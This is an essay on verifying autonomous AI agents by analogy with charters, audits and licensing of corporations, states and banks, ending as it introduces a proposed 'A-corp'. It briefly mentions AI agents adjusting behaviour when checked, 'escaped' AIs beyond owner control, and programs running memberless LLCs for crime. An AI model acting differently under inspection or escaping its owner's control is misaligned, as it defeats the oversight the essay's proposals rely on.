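# What the checks on corporations and states suggest about verifying autonomous AI agents

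## Corporations, states and AI agents as artificial agents

An artificial agent is an entity other than a human being that pursues goals and acts on the world. Corporations and states are the familiar kinds. A bank remains bound by a loan, and a state by a treaty, after everyone who worked on the agreement has retired. AI agents, a more recent kind, are AI systems that plan and take actions over many steps with limited human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

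Societies have spent centuries deciding what corporations and states must show before they may act, and what they must keep showing afterwards. Societies' methods, which include founding documents, legal duties, compulsory publication and outside inspection, have worked unevenly. Developers, businesses and regulators must now similarly decide how much evidence to demand about AI agents, and when to demand it.

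In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) calls states and corporations the forerunners of AI, almost entirely because of what they can do rather than how clever they are. He reads the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes as saying that a state is no smarter than its citizens but can act on a scale that none of them could manage alone, and that its machinery keeps running whether able people or fools are in charge. People dispute how far the comparison extends to AI agents, but states and corporations at least show what it takes for something other than a human being to act in its own right.

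### What makes a group an agent

Hobbes pictured the state as an artificial man, built from moving parts like a watch and stronger than the people it protects. He sets out the legal side of this idea in chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*. He defines a person as anyone whose words and actions count either as his own, which makes him a natural person, or as someone else's, which makes him an artificial one, like an actor speaking through a mask. A crowd becomes one person when every member authorises the same representative to speak and act for all of them. The crowd is still many people, so its unity lies in the representative.

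Members are responsible for their representative's actions only within the authority they gave him, and an outsider who makes an agreement without knowing what that authority is "doth it at his own peril". So verification was a problem from the start, because the other party needs to find out what an agent may do before relying on its word.

The modern theory comes largely from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue in *Group agency* that companies, churches and states can be real agents over and above the individuals who compose them. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) sets three conditions for agency. An agent must represent how things are, have a goal for how they should be, and be able to act on that goal in light of the representation. Firms and states appear to meet all three. List argues for taking this appearance at face value because economists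 and scholars of international relations cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as units with goals. If an explanation requires a property, that is a provisional reason to think the property is real.

Some philosophers deny that groups are agents. They hold that the way individuals vote and bargain inside a group explains everything the group does, and that group agency is a useful fiction. The dispute matters less to someone designing checks than it might seem, because on either view the company owns the factory and owes the debt, so a creditor or regulator has to deal with it as a unit.

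People can act together without forming a group agent. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to reach a drowning child. The rescue succeeds, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if a life raft had been available, or if a child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. A corporation, a church or a club, by contrast, has standing procedures for deciding what to do as circumstances change, and those procedures stay in place when staff change.

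The procedures also explain why a group's views can come apart from its members' views. Imagine a bakery company with three directors, who will build a new plant only if demand is going to rise and the company can borrow cheaply. They vote like this:

| | Will demand rise? | Can we borrow cheaply? | Are both true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
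| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both statements and rejects their combination. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma, and he adds that roughly any method of building a group's view issue by issue from its members' views can produce the same inconsistency. The usual solution is to check each vote against the earlier ones and drop one of them where they conflict. Whichever vote the board drops, the company then holds a position that most of its directors reject. An outsider could interview all three directors and get honest answers, but would still need to know the procedure to know what the bakery will do.

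A corporation also has its own assets and its own lifespan. Susan Watson, a professor of law, stresses in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History* that the company is separate from its shareholders, that its board acts for the capital held in the company, and that the company is potentially immortal. Its contracts remain in force when shareholders sell their shares or directors resign. The law recognises this separateness by treating the company as a legal person that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

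That status depends on a capacity to make commitments, which Pettit thinks group agents have in a rather strong form. A person who fails to act as announced can sometimes plead that he misjudged his own intentions, but a company cannot, because its authorised statement created the intention. States share all these features. They have cabinets and legislatures to decide what they will do, treasuries to pay for it, and debts and treaties that pass from one government to the next.

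### The principal-agent problem

"Agent" is also used here in its legal and economic sense, meaning someone who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal.

A driver takes a car with squealing brakes to a garage. The driver wants safe brakes at a fair price, but the mechanic earns more by replacing the discs as well as the pads. Only the mechanic has looked at the discs, so if he reports that they are worn, the driver cannot easily tell whether this is true. The driver may never find out, since new discs also work well on a car that didn't need them. This is an example of the principal-agent problem, in which the agent (here the mechanic) has different interests from the principal (the driver) and knows things the principal does not. Both conditions matter, because a mechanic on a flat fee would have little reason to invent a fault, and a driver who could measure the discs could check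 the report.

The driver can ask to see the old parts or pay a second garage to look. Both take time or money, and a second opinion isn't worth buying if it costs more than the brake discs. Much of the argument over how closely to check corporations, states or AI agents is likewise about whether a check is worth the time and money it takes.

In a company, the shareholders are roughly in the driver's position and the directors in the mechanic's. Watson credits Adam Smith with the point that separating a company from its investors creates agency problems. But a company also affects people who never hired it, such as neighbours and customers. Directors can serve their shareholders faithfully and still let the company pollute a river, and Watson warns that boards intent on the value of the company's capital may neglect harms that fall outside it. An AI agent raises both the agency problem and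 the problem of harm to outsiders, because it acts for whoever deployed it and its actions can affect strangers.

### Four checks on a listed company

If the bakery company grows and its shares trade on the London Stock Exchange, it faces four kinds of check.

A charter is the public act or registered document that gives an entity legal existence and states its powers. The bakery has a certificate of incorporation from the companies registrar, and articles of association that set out how it appoints directors and what the board may decide. Both are on a public register, so a lender can read them before signing anything.

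A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit. The bakery's directors owe this duty to the company. A director who secretly owns a flour mill may not steer the flour contract towards it, and if he does, the company can sue him.

Disclosure is information that an agent, or those who run it, must give to the public or to an authority. The bakery publishes annual and half-yearly accounts. It must also tell the market promptly about events likely to move its share price, such as contamination that shuts its largest plant.

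In an audit, an independent party examines whether claims are true or standards are met. Once a year, an outside accounting firm checks the bakery's accounts against invoices, bank records and stock counts, then gives an opinion on whether the accounts present a true and fair view. Auditors work from samples, so the opinion offers reasonable assurance, which is less than certainty.

These checks depend on one another. Without an audit, shareholders have only the bakery's word that its disclosures are true, and without a duty of loyalty, a shareholder who learns of the flour contract may have no grounds to sue. The checks also happen at different times. Registration is a form of prior approval, meaning verification that an agent must pass before it may act. For an ordinary company this approval is light, and the registrar does not check whether the founders are prudent or kind. Ordinary companies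 are mostly verified by later checking, which examines what the company has done while it remains free to carry on. The balance between the two depends on the business, so the bakery would need a banking licence before it could take deposits from the public.

### The equivalents for states

The match is looser for states because no registrar stands above them. A constitution serves many of the same purposes as a charter. It creates the offices of government and defines their powers, and in many countries courts can strike down acts that exceed those powers. But a state writes its own constitution and can rewrite it. Oaths of office and the duties of public officials are the closest equivalents to fiduciary duty.

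National audit offices, such as Britain's National Audit Office and the Government Accountability Office in the United States, examine how governments spend public money and report to the legislature. They are independent of the departments they examine but are part of the same state.

Outside checks on states come mostly through treaties. States that have joined the main United Nations human rights treaties send periodic reports to committees of experts, which question the states and publish conclusions. Some arms-control treaties also provide for inspections. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, declare relevant facilities and let international inspectors into them.

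The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses measures called safeguards to verify that states are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. States declare their nuclear material and facilities, and the agency's inspectors check those declarations with visits, measurements, seals and cameras.

### AI agents in late 2026

A person gives an AI agent a goal, and the agent works out the steps, carries them out with its tools, checks the results and retries what failed. Some of the most detailed figures on how much of this happens without help come from OpenAI and concern its own research staff. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (November 2026) reports that agents completed without human intervention 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to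 eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

The volume of work has grown even faster. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same figures, puts the agents' working time at 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, up from 0.5. That is about 46 hours of machine work a day for each researcher, far more than anyone could watch. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once.

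The agents behind these numbers succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring the training of AI models but in only 25% at writing software for running them. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people need substantial effort to correct. OpenAI is also measuring itself, and it cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. Researchers at an AI laboratory presumably also use agents more than most office workers do.

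Outside observers disagree about how to read the trend. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents manage much shorter tasks in real, messy work than forecasts built on benchmarks imply. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Both can be right, because agents may fall well short of these forecasts and still have doubled their success rate on some tasks in seven months. Anyone setting rules for agents has to work with uncertain estimates of capabilities that keep changing.

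### Who has to prove what

An adult human may rent a flat, start a business or publish a pamphlet without first proving good values to anyone. With exceptions for activities such as driving and surgery, the law mostly intervenes only after a person does wrong. This is partly because people have rights, and their freedom does not depend on good character. It is also partly because one person can usually affect only a few others, most people have a conscience, and courts can imprison people who commit crimes.

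Those practical assurances are weaker for a corporation. Nobody can jail it, and Watson lists features of the modern company that work against conscience, such as having different people own the company, make its decisions and carry them out. So the bakery registers, publishes and submits to audit, and a bank does more. List would go further in high-stakes settings, where he proposes that regulators permit powerful organisations to operate only if they have structures that make them fit to be held responsible. He extends this rule to autonomous AI systems, with their legal representatives as a fallback.

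An AI agent resembles a person in that one can talk to it and ask for its reasons, but it resembles a company in that it works for someone else and cannot be imprisoned. People get wide freedom without having to prove that their values are good, while artificial agents such as companies usually do not. Which group does an AI agent belong in, and how much should it be checked as a result?

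## Judging whether the comparison with AI agents holds

The case for checking AI agents in the way that societies check corporations and states rests on a short argument:

1. AI agents share the features that make corporations and states dangerous. They can act on a large scale, they do not age or retire, and nobody can imprison them or count on their conscience.
2. Societies check corporations and states because of those features, and not because these bodies have human members.
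3. Agents that are dangerous in the same way should face comparable checks, unless some other difference between them matters.
4. Therefore AI agents should face checks comparable to those on corporations and states, and should have more to prove than a natural person does.

Most of the published disagreement concerns the "unless" clause in step 3. Critics point out that AI agents have no human members, that they might one day have moral claims of their own, that their owners can copy them, and that companies accept checks in return for rights. Steps 1 and 2 also need testing.

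### Do AI agents share the dangerous features?

In *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (2023), a public interview, Lewis and Runciman discuss the dangers of states and corporations that run impersonally. Runciman compares nuclear deterrence to a game of chicken, in which a government gains by taking people out of the decision because a machine will have no qualms. On this view, AI extends the way bureaucracies already remove individual hesitation from large decisions. TUM's lecture announcement, *Digital Democracies Lecture Series hosts David Runciman* (2024), concludes that societies must make the checks they apply to governments and corporations relevant to AI.

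In his August 2023 New Statesman review of *The Handover*, Oliver Eagleton objects that Runciman never properly defines "artificial" and uses it as if it meant "collective", which would make a trade union as inhuman as a chatbot. This is a fair objection to Runciman's larger claim that states, corporations and AIs may have more in common with each other than with us. It matters less for step 1, which only requires that they share certain features, and we can look for those one at a time.

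AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between three ways of outperforming a human mind: thinking faster, thinking better, and combining many minds. Corporations come closest to the third. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page on a website that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky helped set up, illustrates the limits of combining minds. A company the size of Microsoft that took up the board game Go in 2010 could have done little better than pick its strongest player, but Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. Scale therefore makes a corporation powerful where it can divide the work among many people, and an owner who runs many AI agents at once can divide work in the same way.

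Not every AI agent has this kind of power. List thinks robotic floor cleaners and automated trains in tunnels create no new kind of risk. He is concerned about systems that move fairly freely in an uncontrolled environment, as driverless cars do, or that make high-stakes decisions on their own.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) make a similar distinction in *The Digital Gorilla*. They argue that some AI systems now hold power in their own right and should count as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, with checks and balances among all four. This claim is about what the systems do and does not depend on whether they are conscious or deserve to be legal persons. They mean systems that decide things that matter to people, coordinate activity on a large scale, and shape what others can choose, such as those that screen job applicants, decide on loans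 or trade on financial markets.

An agent that sorts one family's holiday photographs does none of this. Step 1 is therefore true of only some AI agents, and the conclusion can apply only to those.

### What the checks are for

A bank needs a licence and a village choir doesn't, although both consist of people. Surgeons and airline pilots, who are natural persons, also need licences. These cases are good evidence for step 2, because in them the strictness of the check depends on how much harm the person or organisation could do, regardless of whether it has human members.

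Checks on corporations and states may work because these institutions are made up of people. A fine changes a company's behaviour because its shareholders dislike losing money and its managers dislike losing their jobs. An audit can succeed because a clerk reports being told to falsify an invoice. Without people, the reasons for checking would remain, but some of the methods would stop working.

### The missing human members

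Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, argues that the analogy between corporations and AI fails on traceability. Corporations are made up of people, so an investigator can ultimately trace their decisions to someone. An AI system is an artefact whose actions may be opaque even to its makers.

List, who favours the comparison, accepts part of this. He writes that humans make up a group agent but typically only cause an AI system to exist. A company's beliefs and actions depend entirely on those of its members, under the company's rules. An AI agent, once running, does not depend on its designers in this way.

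In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) imagine a racist programmer who builds an AI system that approves mortgages in a racist pattern. The programmer later gives up his racist beliefs, but the system goes on as before. If every member of a racist organisation had the same change of heart, they would start removing its racist policies. Bhargava and Velasquez conclude that theories of corporate responsibility have little to teach us about the responsibility of AI agents. Punishing a company can push its members to reform it, but an AI agent has no members who could respond in this way.

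Arbital adds that the people inside a corporation limit what it does. Tobacco companies have behaved psychopathically towards the outside world, but their staff would probably balk at a plan that would kill the staff too. Managers also face personal penalties. For example, those who arranged the murder of a rival's chief executive would risk prison, while much of the benefit would go to others.

These are real differences, but I don't think they support lighter checks on AI agents.

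Chesterman's contrast overstates how well responsibility can be traced within companies. List gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, yet nobody bore legal responsibility to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Workers' refusal to cooperate, the brake that Arbital describes, is also weakest when the harm falls on people outside the company. Tobacco workers might have refused to kill themselves, but enough of them kept making cigarettes for the companies to continue selling them.

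Bhargava and Velasquez are writing about blame, but checking something doesn't require blaming it. Engineers inspect bridges without holding them responsible for anything. In fact, the mortgage example is a good argument for inspecting the AI agent itself, because a reformed programmer would pass any interview while his system kept rejecting applicants.

Even if bridges will do as a precedent for verifying AI agents, companies are a closer one, because a company can adjust to a check in a way that a bridge can't. For example, it can tidy its books before the auditors arrive. An AI agent that pursues goals may also be able to adjust its behavior when it is checked.

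Without human members, AI agents lack some of the safeguards that corporations and states have, and something has to replace them. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) describes one possible replacement, a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues to design agents that refuse unlawful instructions. Employees already have a conscience, but somebody would have to verify that such an agent really does refuse, and it is uncertain whether an audit could establish that.

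### Checking the company instead

Runciman says in the interview that if killer robots wipe us out, it will be because we lost control of our political and economic machines, not of the robots. This suggests a simpler policy of checking the companies and governments that use AI agents, but not the agents themselves.

Chesterman's near-term advice is similar. The law already treats a trading algorithm as an extension of the person who uses it, much as it treats a pen. He would build on that by making code traceable, imposing strict duties of oversight, and requiring owners to set money aside for potential harms.

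For many agents this is probably enough. It works less well when the company cannot predict what its agent will do, because an honest company can only report what it knows. It fails when there is no company to ask. Brensing cites work by Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind on two such cases: an "escaped" AI that acts beyond its owner's control, and an "orphan" AI whose owner has disappeared.

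The policy also relies on institutions that themselves need checking. In *Cyborgs Old & New*, a review of *The Handover*, Smith agrees with Runciman that states and corporations are the best means of restraining AI, but complains that both are using it in ways that undermine freedom. Checks on the owner and checks on the agent therefore serve different purposes, and a high-stakes agent needs both.

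### Moral claims

Auditing a company does not wrong the company itself. The audit may waste the shareholders' money or the staff's time, but the company has no feelings or private life. List calls a company's rights derivative, meaning that they are justified by the good they do for others. A university, for example, can own buildings because that helps it teach people. List and Pettit both hold that group agents have no claims beyond the interests of the individuals they affect.

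AI agents might differ from companies in whether they matter in themselves. List proposes that only a being that has, or could have, subjective experience can matter in this way. In 2021, he thought neither companies nor existing AI systems met this condition, because neither processed information in the highly integrated way a mammal's cortex does. He thought companies were unlikely ever to meet it, but he did not rule it out for future AI. His confidence about the AI systems of the time rests largely on one theory of consciousness, integrated information theory, though he notes that other theories might support similar conclusions.

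If an AI agent had experiences, some kinds of verification could wrong it. Reading all its internal states might resemble reading a person's diary, and running thousands of copies through distressing tests might be worse. Brensing, whose AGI Rights Project has a stake in the question, argues that because AI consciousness is uncertain, there should be options between complete control and complete exclusion.

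But moral claims do not exempt anyone from checks. Pilots have full moral standing and still have to pass medical examinations. Brensing himself separates moral status from legal agency, arguing that animals can have moral status without being legal agents, and that corporations are legal agents with no moral status.

The objection is stronger against the last part of the argument, that an AI agent should have to prove more than a person. People are free partly by right, and an AI agent with similar claims could complain if its freedom depended on constant proof. For now, the evidence for such claims is weak, and the possible harm to people from an unchecked high-stakes agent is much easier to establish. That justifies stricter treatment today, but it would need reconsidering if the evidence changed.

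### Copying and speed

In his introduction to the book, Runciman emphasizes that modern states and corporations are replicable. He suggests that Denmark and South Korea are both prosperous because a similar blueprint works in very different places. But founders who copy a corporate blueprint still have to hire new people, who bring their own habits and doubts. Copying an AI agent reproduces the whole agent, including its faults.

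Suppose a clerk pays 40 invoices a day and makes a serious mistake once in 10,000. That comes to about one mistake a year. An AI agent with the same error rate, running as a thousand copies that each pay 40 invoices a day, would make four serious mistakes a day. The mistakes may also happen together, because if one copy misreads an invoice format, the others probably will too.

An agent can be copied, which is a reason to ask more of it than of an equally careful clerk. Copying also helps the checker, who can learn something about all the copies by testing one, though less if they have different tools or instructions.

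Arbital lists further differences, most of which concern a hypothetical superintelligence. Such a system could think much faster than people or corporations can react, improve its own basic algorithms, and coordinate perfectly with its copies. A corporation has no such speed advantage over its staff, and its rivals, governments and trading partners move at the same human pace. Arbital therefore warns against arguing that superintelligent AI is no more dangerous than corporations merely because we have lived with corporations.

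That warning is right. The comparison can show that an agent with a corporation's reach should face at least the kind of scrutiny a corporation faces, but it can't show that this scrutiny would be enough. An annual audit suits a business whose affairs change over months, but an agent that does a month's work in an afternoon could cause a lot of trouble between audits.

Robert Miles, in the video *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation?*, describes some people who conclude from the same comparison that corporations are themselves a kind of misaligned superintelligence and need much tighter control. They may have a point, but that is no reason to check AI agents less.

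### Rights that come with the checks

Companies are legal persons, and their shareholders usually risk only what they invested. In the United States, companies also have broad rights to spend money on political speech, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Citizens United*. Disclosure and audit are usually explained as among the conditions companies accept in return for these privileges, though the history may be more complicated. An AI agent has none of these privileges, so it may seem unfair or illogical to impose the same conditions on it.

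There is also a worry that if regulators apply these checks to AI agents, the agents will gain the rights that come with them. Chesterman discusses a 2017 suggestion by the European Parliament that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim against the car, which owns nothing. The engineers who made the car autonomous could then say they did not control what it did.

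Brensing offers a way to separate the two. Drawing on the legal theorist Visa Kurki, he treats legal personhood as a bundle of separate rights, duties and powers, which lawmakers can combine differently for different purposes. They can also grant legal agency conditionally and revoke it. So a legislature could require AI agents, or their owners, to keep records and submit to inspections without giving the agents a right to political speech.

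Existing law already governs things that are not legal persons. Regulators test medicines, for example, though medicines have no rights. Chesterman points to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in the United States, which recognises deals made by electronic agents without treating the software as a person.

An AI agent's owner gives it passwords, a budget and permission to act. The complaint about unfairness also leaves out these powers, which make the agent useful and could make it harmful. They are a sufficient reason for checks, whether or not the agent has any legal rights.

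### Prior approval and later checking

The argument holds despite these objections for AI agents powerful enough to do serious harm. But "comparable checks" could mean two very different things, because societies do not check all corporations in the same way.

The bakery's founders did not have to prove they had good values to register it, and neither do the founders of most corporations. Ordinary companies are therefore a precedent for checking AI agents after they start operating, rather than requiring them to prove good values first.

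Banks, drug makers and nuclear operators do need prior approval, but they do not have to show good values in general to get it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues mention the American drug law of 1962, under which the regulator reviews whether a medicine is safe and effective. Critics have complained ever since that these reviews delay useful treatments. A nuclear operator has to satisfy the regulator about its plant and procedures. Bank regulators look at capital and business plans, and they commonly vet senior managers for honesty as well. This vetting is the closest of these checks to a test of values, but it examines the people who run the bank, and an AI agent has no people inside it to examine.

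List would require more of AI systems in high-stakes settings, unless their legal representatives took full responsibility for them. A system can be held responsible only if it can judge what is right and wrong and act on that judgement, has the information it needs to do so, and has control over its choices. He sees two ways to build such a system. Engineers could program moral rules into it, which makes compliance easier to verify in advance, but moral rules are very hard to write down completely. Or they could train it on examples of good decisions, which may capture human judgement better but makes reliability harder to verify.

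Current law has no such general test, even for powerful corporations. The history of company registration therefore cannot support List's proposal, which has to be judged on its own merits.

The bakery and the bank differ in whether it would be too late to act after something went wrong. If the bakery sells bad bread, customers soon complain, and it can recall the bread and pay compensation. If a bank gambles with its deposits, it may lose the money before the annual accounts appear. A fine can't undo the damage from a reactor accident. Harm from a medicine can look like the illness it was meant to treat, so it may take a trial to detect it.

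The same test sorts AI agents:

| What the AI agent does | Closest precedent | What the precedent supports |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts letters or plans trips, and a person approves each one | An office tool | Ordinary supervision |
| Orders flour for the bakery within a monthly limit | An ordinary company | Identification of the owner, then later checking of records |
| Moves customers' savings or approves loans | A bank | Prior approval, then continuing supervision |
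| Changes patients' doses without a doctor's decision | A drug maker | Trials before use, then monitoring for harm |
| Controls a power grid or can break into critical computer systems | A nuclear operator | Prior approval of the agent and its safeguards, then inspection |

The last three rows combine prior approval with later checking because approval alone goes out of date. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues observe that testing regimes borrowed from aviation, medicine and nuclear power assume that someone can specify and contain the risks in advance. That assumption fits poorly with AI systems that adapt. A year after approval, a pill has the same ingredients, but an AI agent may have new tools, new instructions and a new underlying model.

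An agent can also move between rows much more easily than a company can. The bakery could not become a bank by accident, but the agent that orders its flour could start moving other people's money if someone gave it the wrong password. Approval therefore has to cover what an agent can access as well as the task its owner intends.

An agent's skills matter as well as its job. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues criticise the European Union's AI Act for sorting systems mainly by how people use them, so that scrutiny comes after developers have settled what the systems can do. If a trip-planning agent runs on a model that can break into critical computer systems, its modest job is not enough to put it in the first row. Its owner would also need to show that the agent cannot use that skill while planning trips.

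## Granting legal existence and keeping the power to withdraw it

Whoever approves an AI agent must also decide how to withdraw that approval. Governments have faced the same decision about companies for more than four centuries, and have usually found it easier to grant a freedom than to take it away.

### From royal charters to open registration

In sixteenth-century England, investors who wanted their business to be a legal person had to ask the Crown for a charter, and the Crown granted these one at a time. Watson gives the example of the Mines Royal, a mining venture that Elizabeth I chartered in 1568. The charter justified the grant on the grounds that mining would benefit the realm, and it made the named investors "one body politic" that would last for ever.

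The East India companies received much more power, on terms that looked strict. Elizabeth I chartered the English company in 1600 for fifteen years, with a monopoly on English trade with Asia. The Crown could end the charter on two years' notice if the trade did not profit the country. The States General, the Dutch federal assembly, chartered a rival company in 1602 for 21 years and let it build forts, sign treaties and fight wars. In principle, an expiry date is a strong check because the company has to apply for renewal.

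Both governments soon loosened these terms. The Dutch charter promised investors a full set of accounts after ten years and a chance to take their money out, but the directors persuaded the States General to release them from this promise. James I dropped the English company's expiry date in 1609. Its charter of 1657 made its capital permanent, as Watson describes, and by the late eighteenth century the company had its own army and ruled much of India. Parliament began to restrict the company in 1773, but took over its government of India only in 1858, after a large rebellion. The company had lent the state money, and many members of Parliament held its shares. The Crown had ended the Virginia Company much more easily in 1624, when that company was close to bankruptcy and many of its colonists had died.

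In the early nineteenth century, a British business could usually become a corporation only through a royal charter or its own Act of Parliament. Both were slow, expensive and open to favouritism. The Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 let founders create a company by registering it with a public official. In 1855 Parliament limited the liability of shareholders in qualifying companies to the amount they had agreed to invest. From 1856, seven people could form a limited company by signing a short document.

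Officials who granted charters judged whether each company would be useful, whereas registrars mainly checked that its papers were complete. Registration was fairer to newcomers, who no longer needed political connections. Fairness to newcomers also counts against licensing every AI agent individually, since a large developer could afford the process much more easily than a small one. But a registrar who doesn't ask what a company is for has little chance of stopping a harmful one.

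### Freedom without the checks

The history of British company law fits badly with the usual description of disclosure and audit as conditions of limited liability. The 1844 Act required companies to have their balance sheets audited while shareholders were still liable for all the company's debts. Parliament granted limited liability in 1855 and made audit optional in 1856. Robert Lowe, the minister responsible for the 1856 Act, thought shareholders could look after themselves. Parliament did not restore compulsory audit for companies in general until 1900, so for 44 years a British company could have limited liability without being audited.

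Banks were a partial exception. The City of Glasgow Bank collapsed in 1878 after its directors falsified its accounts, and the next year Parliament required audits for banks that newly registered with limited liability.

Many other companies hired auditors voluntarily because investors wanted them. This is some evidence for Lowe's view, but voluntary auditing only helps people who have something to bargain with, such as investors, who can refuse to buy shares in a company that has no auditor. People who live beside the company's factory have no such bargaining power.

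Large gaps remain. Most private companies in the United States publish no accounts, and small British companies can file brief, unaudited ones. Britain began requiring company directors to prove their identity to the registrar only in November 2025, 181 years after the 1844 Act. Before that, a fraudster could register a company under an invented name with little risk that anyone would notice.

States fit the description even less well, because no one charters a state. A state comes into being when a government controls a territory and its people. Other governments then decide whether to deal with it. They can refuse to recognise it or impose sanctions, but they can't strike it off a register as they can a company.

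Artificial agents such as corporations have sometimes received freedom before the checks on them were in place, and legislators often added a missing check only after a disaster. This is a practical reason to attach the checks to an AI agent's freedom from the start.

### When a charter becomes a contract

A royal charter of 1769 created Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, under 12 trustees who chose their own successors. In 1816 the state legislature renamed the college Dartmouth University, raised the number of trustees to 21 and added a board of overseers. Together these changes gave the state effective control. The old trustees sued William Woodward, the college's former treasurer, who had sided with the state and kept the college's records and seal.

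The US Constitution forbids states from passing laws that impair contracts. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court held that the college's charter was a contract. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that donors had given money because the Crown promised that the trustees would manage it on the charter's terms. New Hampshire took on the Crown's obligations at independence. The state's 1816 laws impaired the contract by replacing the trustees' control with the state's own, so they were void.

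The decision protected private corporations from the legislatures that created them. But Justice Joseph Story pointed out in a separate opinion that a legislature granting a charter could reserve the power to change it later. States began writing that reservation into new charters, then into their general company laws and constitutions. In *Greenwood v. Freight Company*, in the early 1880s, the Supreme Court let Massachusetts repeal a railway's charter because the state had reserved the power to do so. The shareholders kept their rights in the company's property.

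An AI agent's owner could make a claim like the trustees'. A business that has built its service around an approved agent may argue that a regulator who withdraws the approval has broken a promise or taken its property. To prevent this, the original licence should state that the regulator may narrow, suspend or end the permission, and specify on what grounds and how quickly it may do so. Such a term is much harder to add later, when the owner has a reason to refuse it.

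Private grants need the same care. If the bakery gives its flour-buying agent access to a bank account, the bakery should be able to cancel that access without the agent's cooperation.

### Moving to an easier registrar

A reserved power does little if the company can move to another state. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered Standard Oil of Ohio to leave the trust that controlled it and many other oil companies. The business regrouped in New Jersey, where the law allowed one company to own others. New Jersey earned large fees from such companies. When it tightened its rules in 1913, many of them moved to Delaware, which remains the legal home of most large American companies.

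The law professor Roberta Romano called this competition the genius of American corporate law, because states that want the fees have to pay attention to what investors need. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, replies that the competition would matter less if company law affected only shareholders and managers, who take part voluntarily, but it also determines who can control a company and what the government can find out about it. He expects competition between registrars to end in no meaningful regulation.

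LoPucki's prediction is too strong for companies as a whole, since a Delaware company that sells food in Ohio must still obey Ohio's food laws. But his argument shows why the jurisdiction that registers an AI agent shouldn't be the only one with power over it. Authorities where the agent acts need their own power to exclude it, or its owner will register it wherever the rules are weakest.

### Banks as the stricter model

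The founders of a British bank register a company like anyone else. They must then persuade the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England, to let it take deposits. They submit evidence about its capital, plans and managers, and explain how it would cope with losses. The regulator can approve a new bank to hold only a small amount of deposits while it finishes building its systems. After the bank opens fully, supervisors continue to monitor it and can limit its business or cancel its permission.

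Suddenly closing a bank can hurt the depositors its licence is meant to protect, so regulators also plan for failure. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in the United States tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next day. That weekend, the Bank of England sold the bank's British subsidiary to HSBC for £1, and the subsidiary's customers kept their accounts.

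The British sale shows that a regulator can end a bank's independence in days without cutting off its customers. American supervisors had found serious weaknesses in how Silicon Valley Bank managed its risks, but did not make the bank fix them before the run.

Bank chartering permits only named activities and requires a plan for stopping them, and both features suit AI agents that could do serious harm. A hospital that lets an agent adjust patients' doses needs staff who can take over if a regulator suspends the agent. Otherwise the regulator may hesitate to suspend even a faulty agent, because so many patients depend on it.

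### Software in control of a company

It may already be possible to put software in charge of an ordinary company. LoPucki builds on the work of Shawn Bayern, a law professor who described a way to do this in 2014. Bayern's method uses an American limited liability company, or LLC, whose members can largely write their own internal rules. A person forms an LLC and signs an agreement that commits it to do whatever a particular program decides. The person then resigns, leaving the LLC with no members and the program in control.

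The program does not become a legal person, but it can use the LLC's rights to own property, make contracts and hire lawyers. It could also form more LLCs and put other programs in charge of them. Some lawyers doubt that Bayern's last step works, because many states require an LLC to be wound up after a few months without members. But the result would be much the same if an owner stayed on and never intervened.

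LoPucki calls a company with no human controller an algorithmic entity. He expects such entities to do best in crime, because software doesn't fear capture and can't be imprisoned. A supplier who deals with an LLC sees a name and a bank account, and may not realise that no human is making the decisions. LoPucki adds that most American states register companies without collecting their owners' names, so they can't identify the owners when the police ask.

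Congress later passed a law that required many companies to report their owners to the Treasury. But Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, note that companies formed in the United States are currently exempt. Some types of company have stricter rules about who may run them. Delaware, for instance, requires the directors of its corporations to be human.

### The A-corp

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib share much of LoPucki's worry but propose almost the opposite remedy. LoPucki fears that legal identity will help software hide, while they want to give AI agents a legal identity so that courts can find them.

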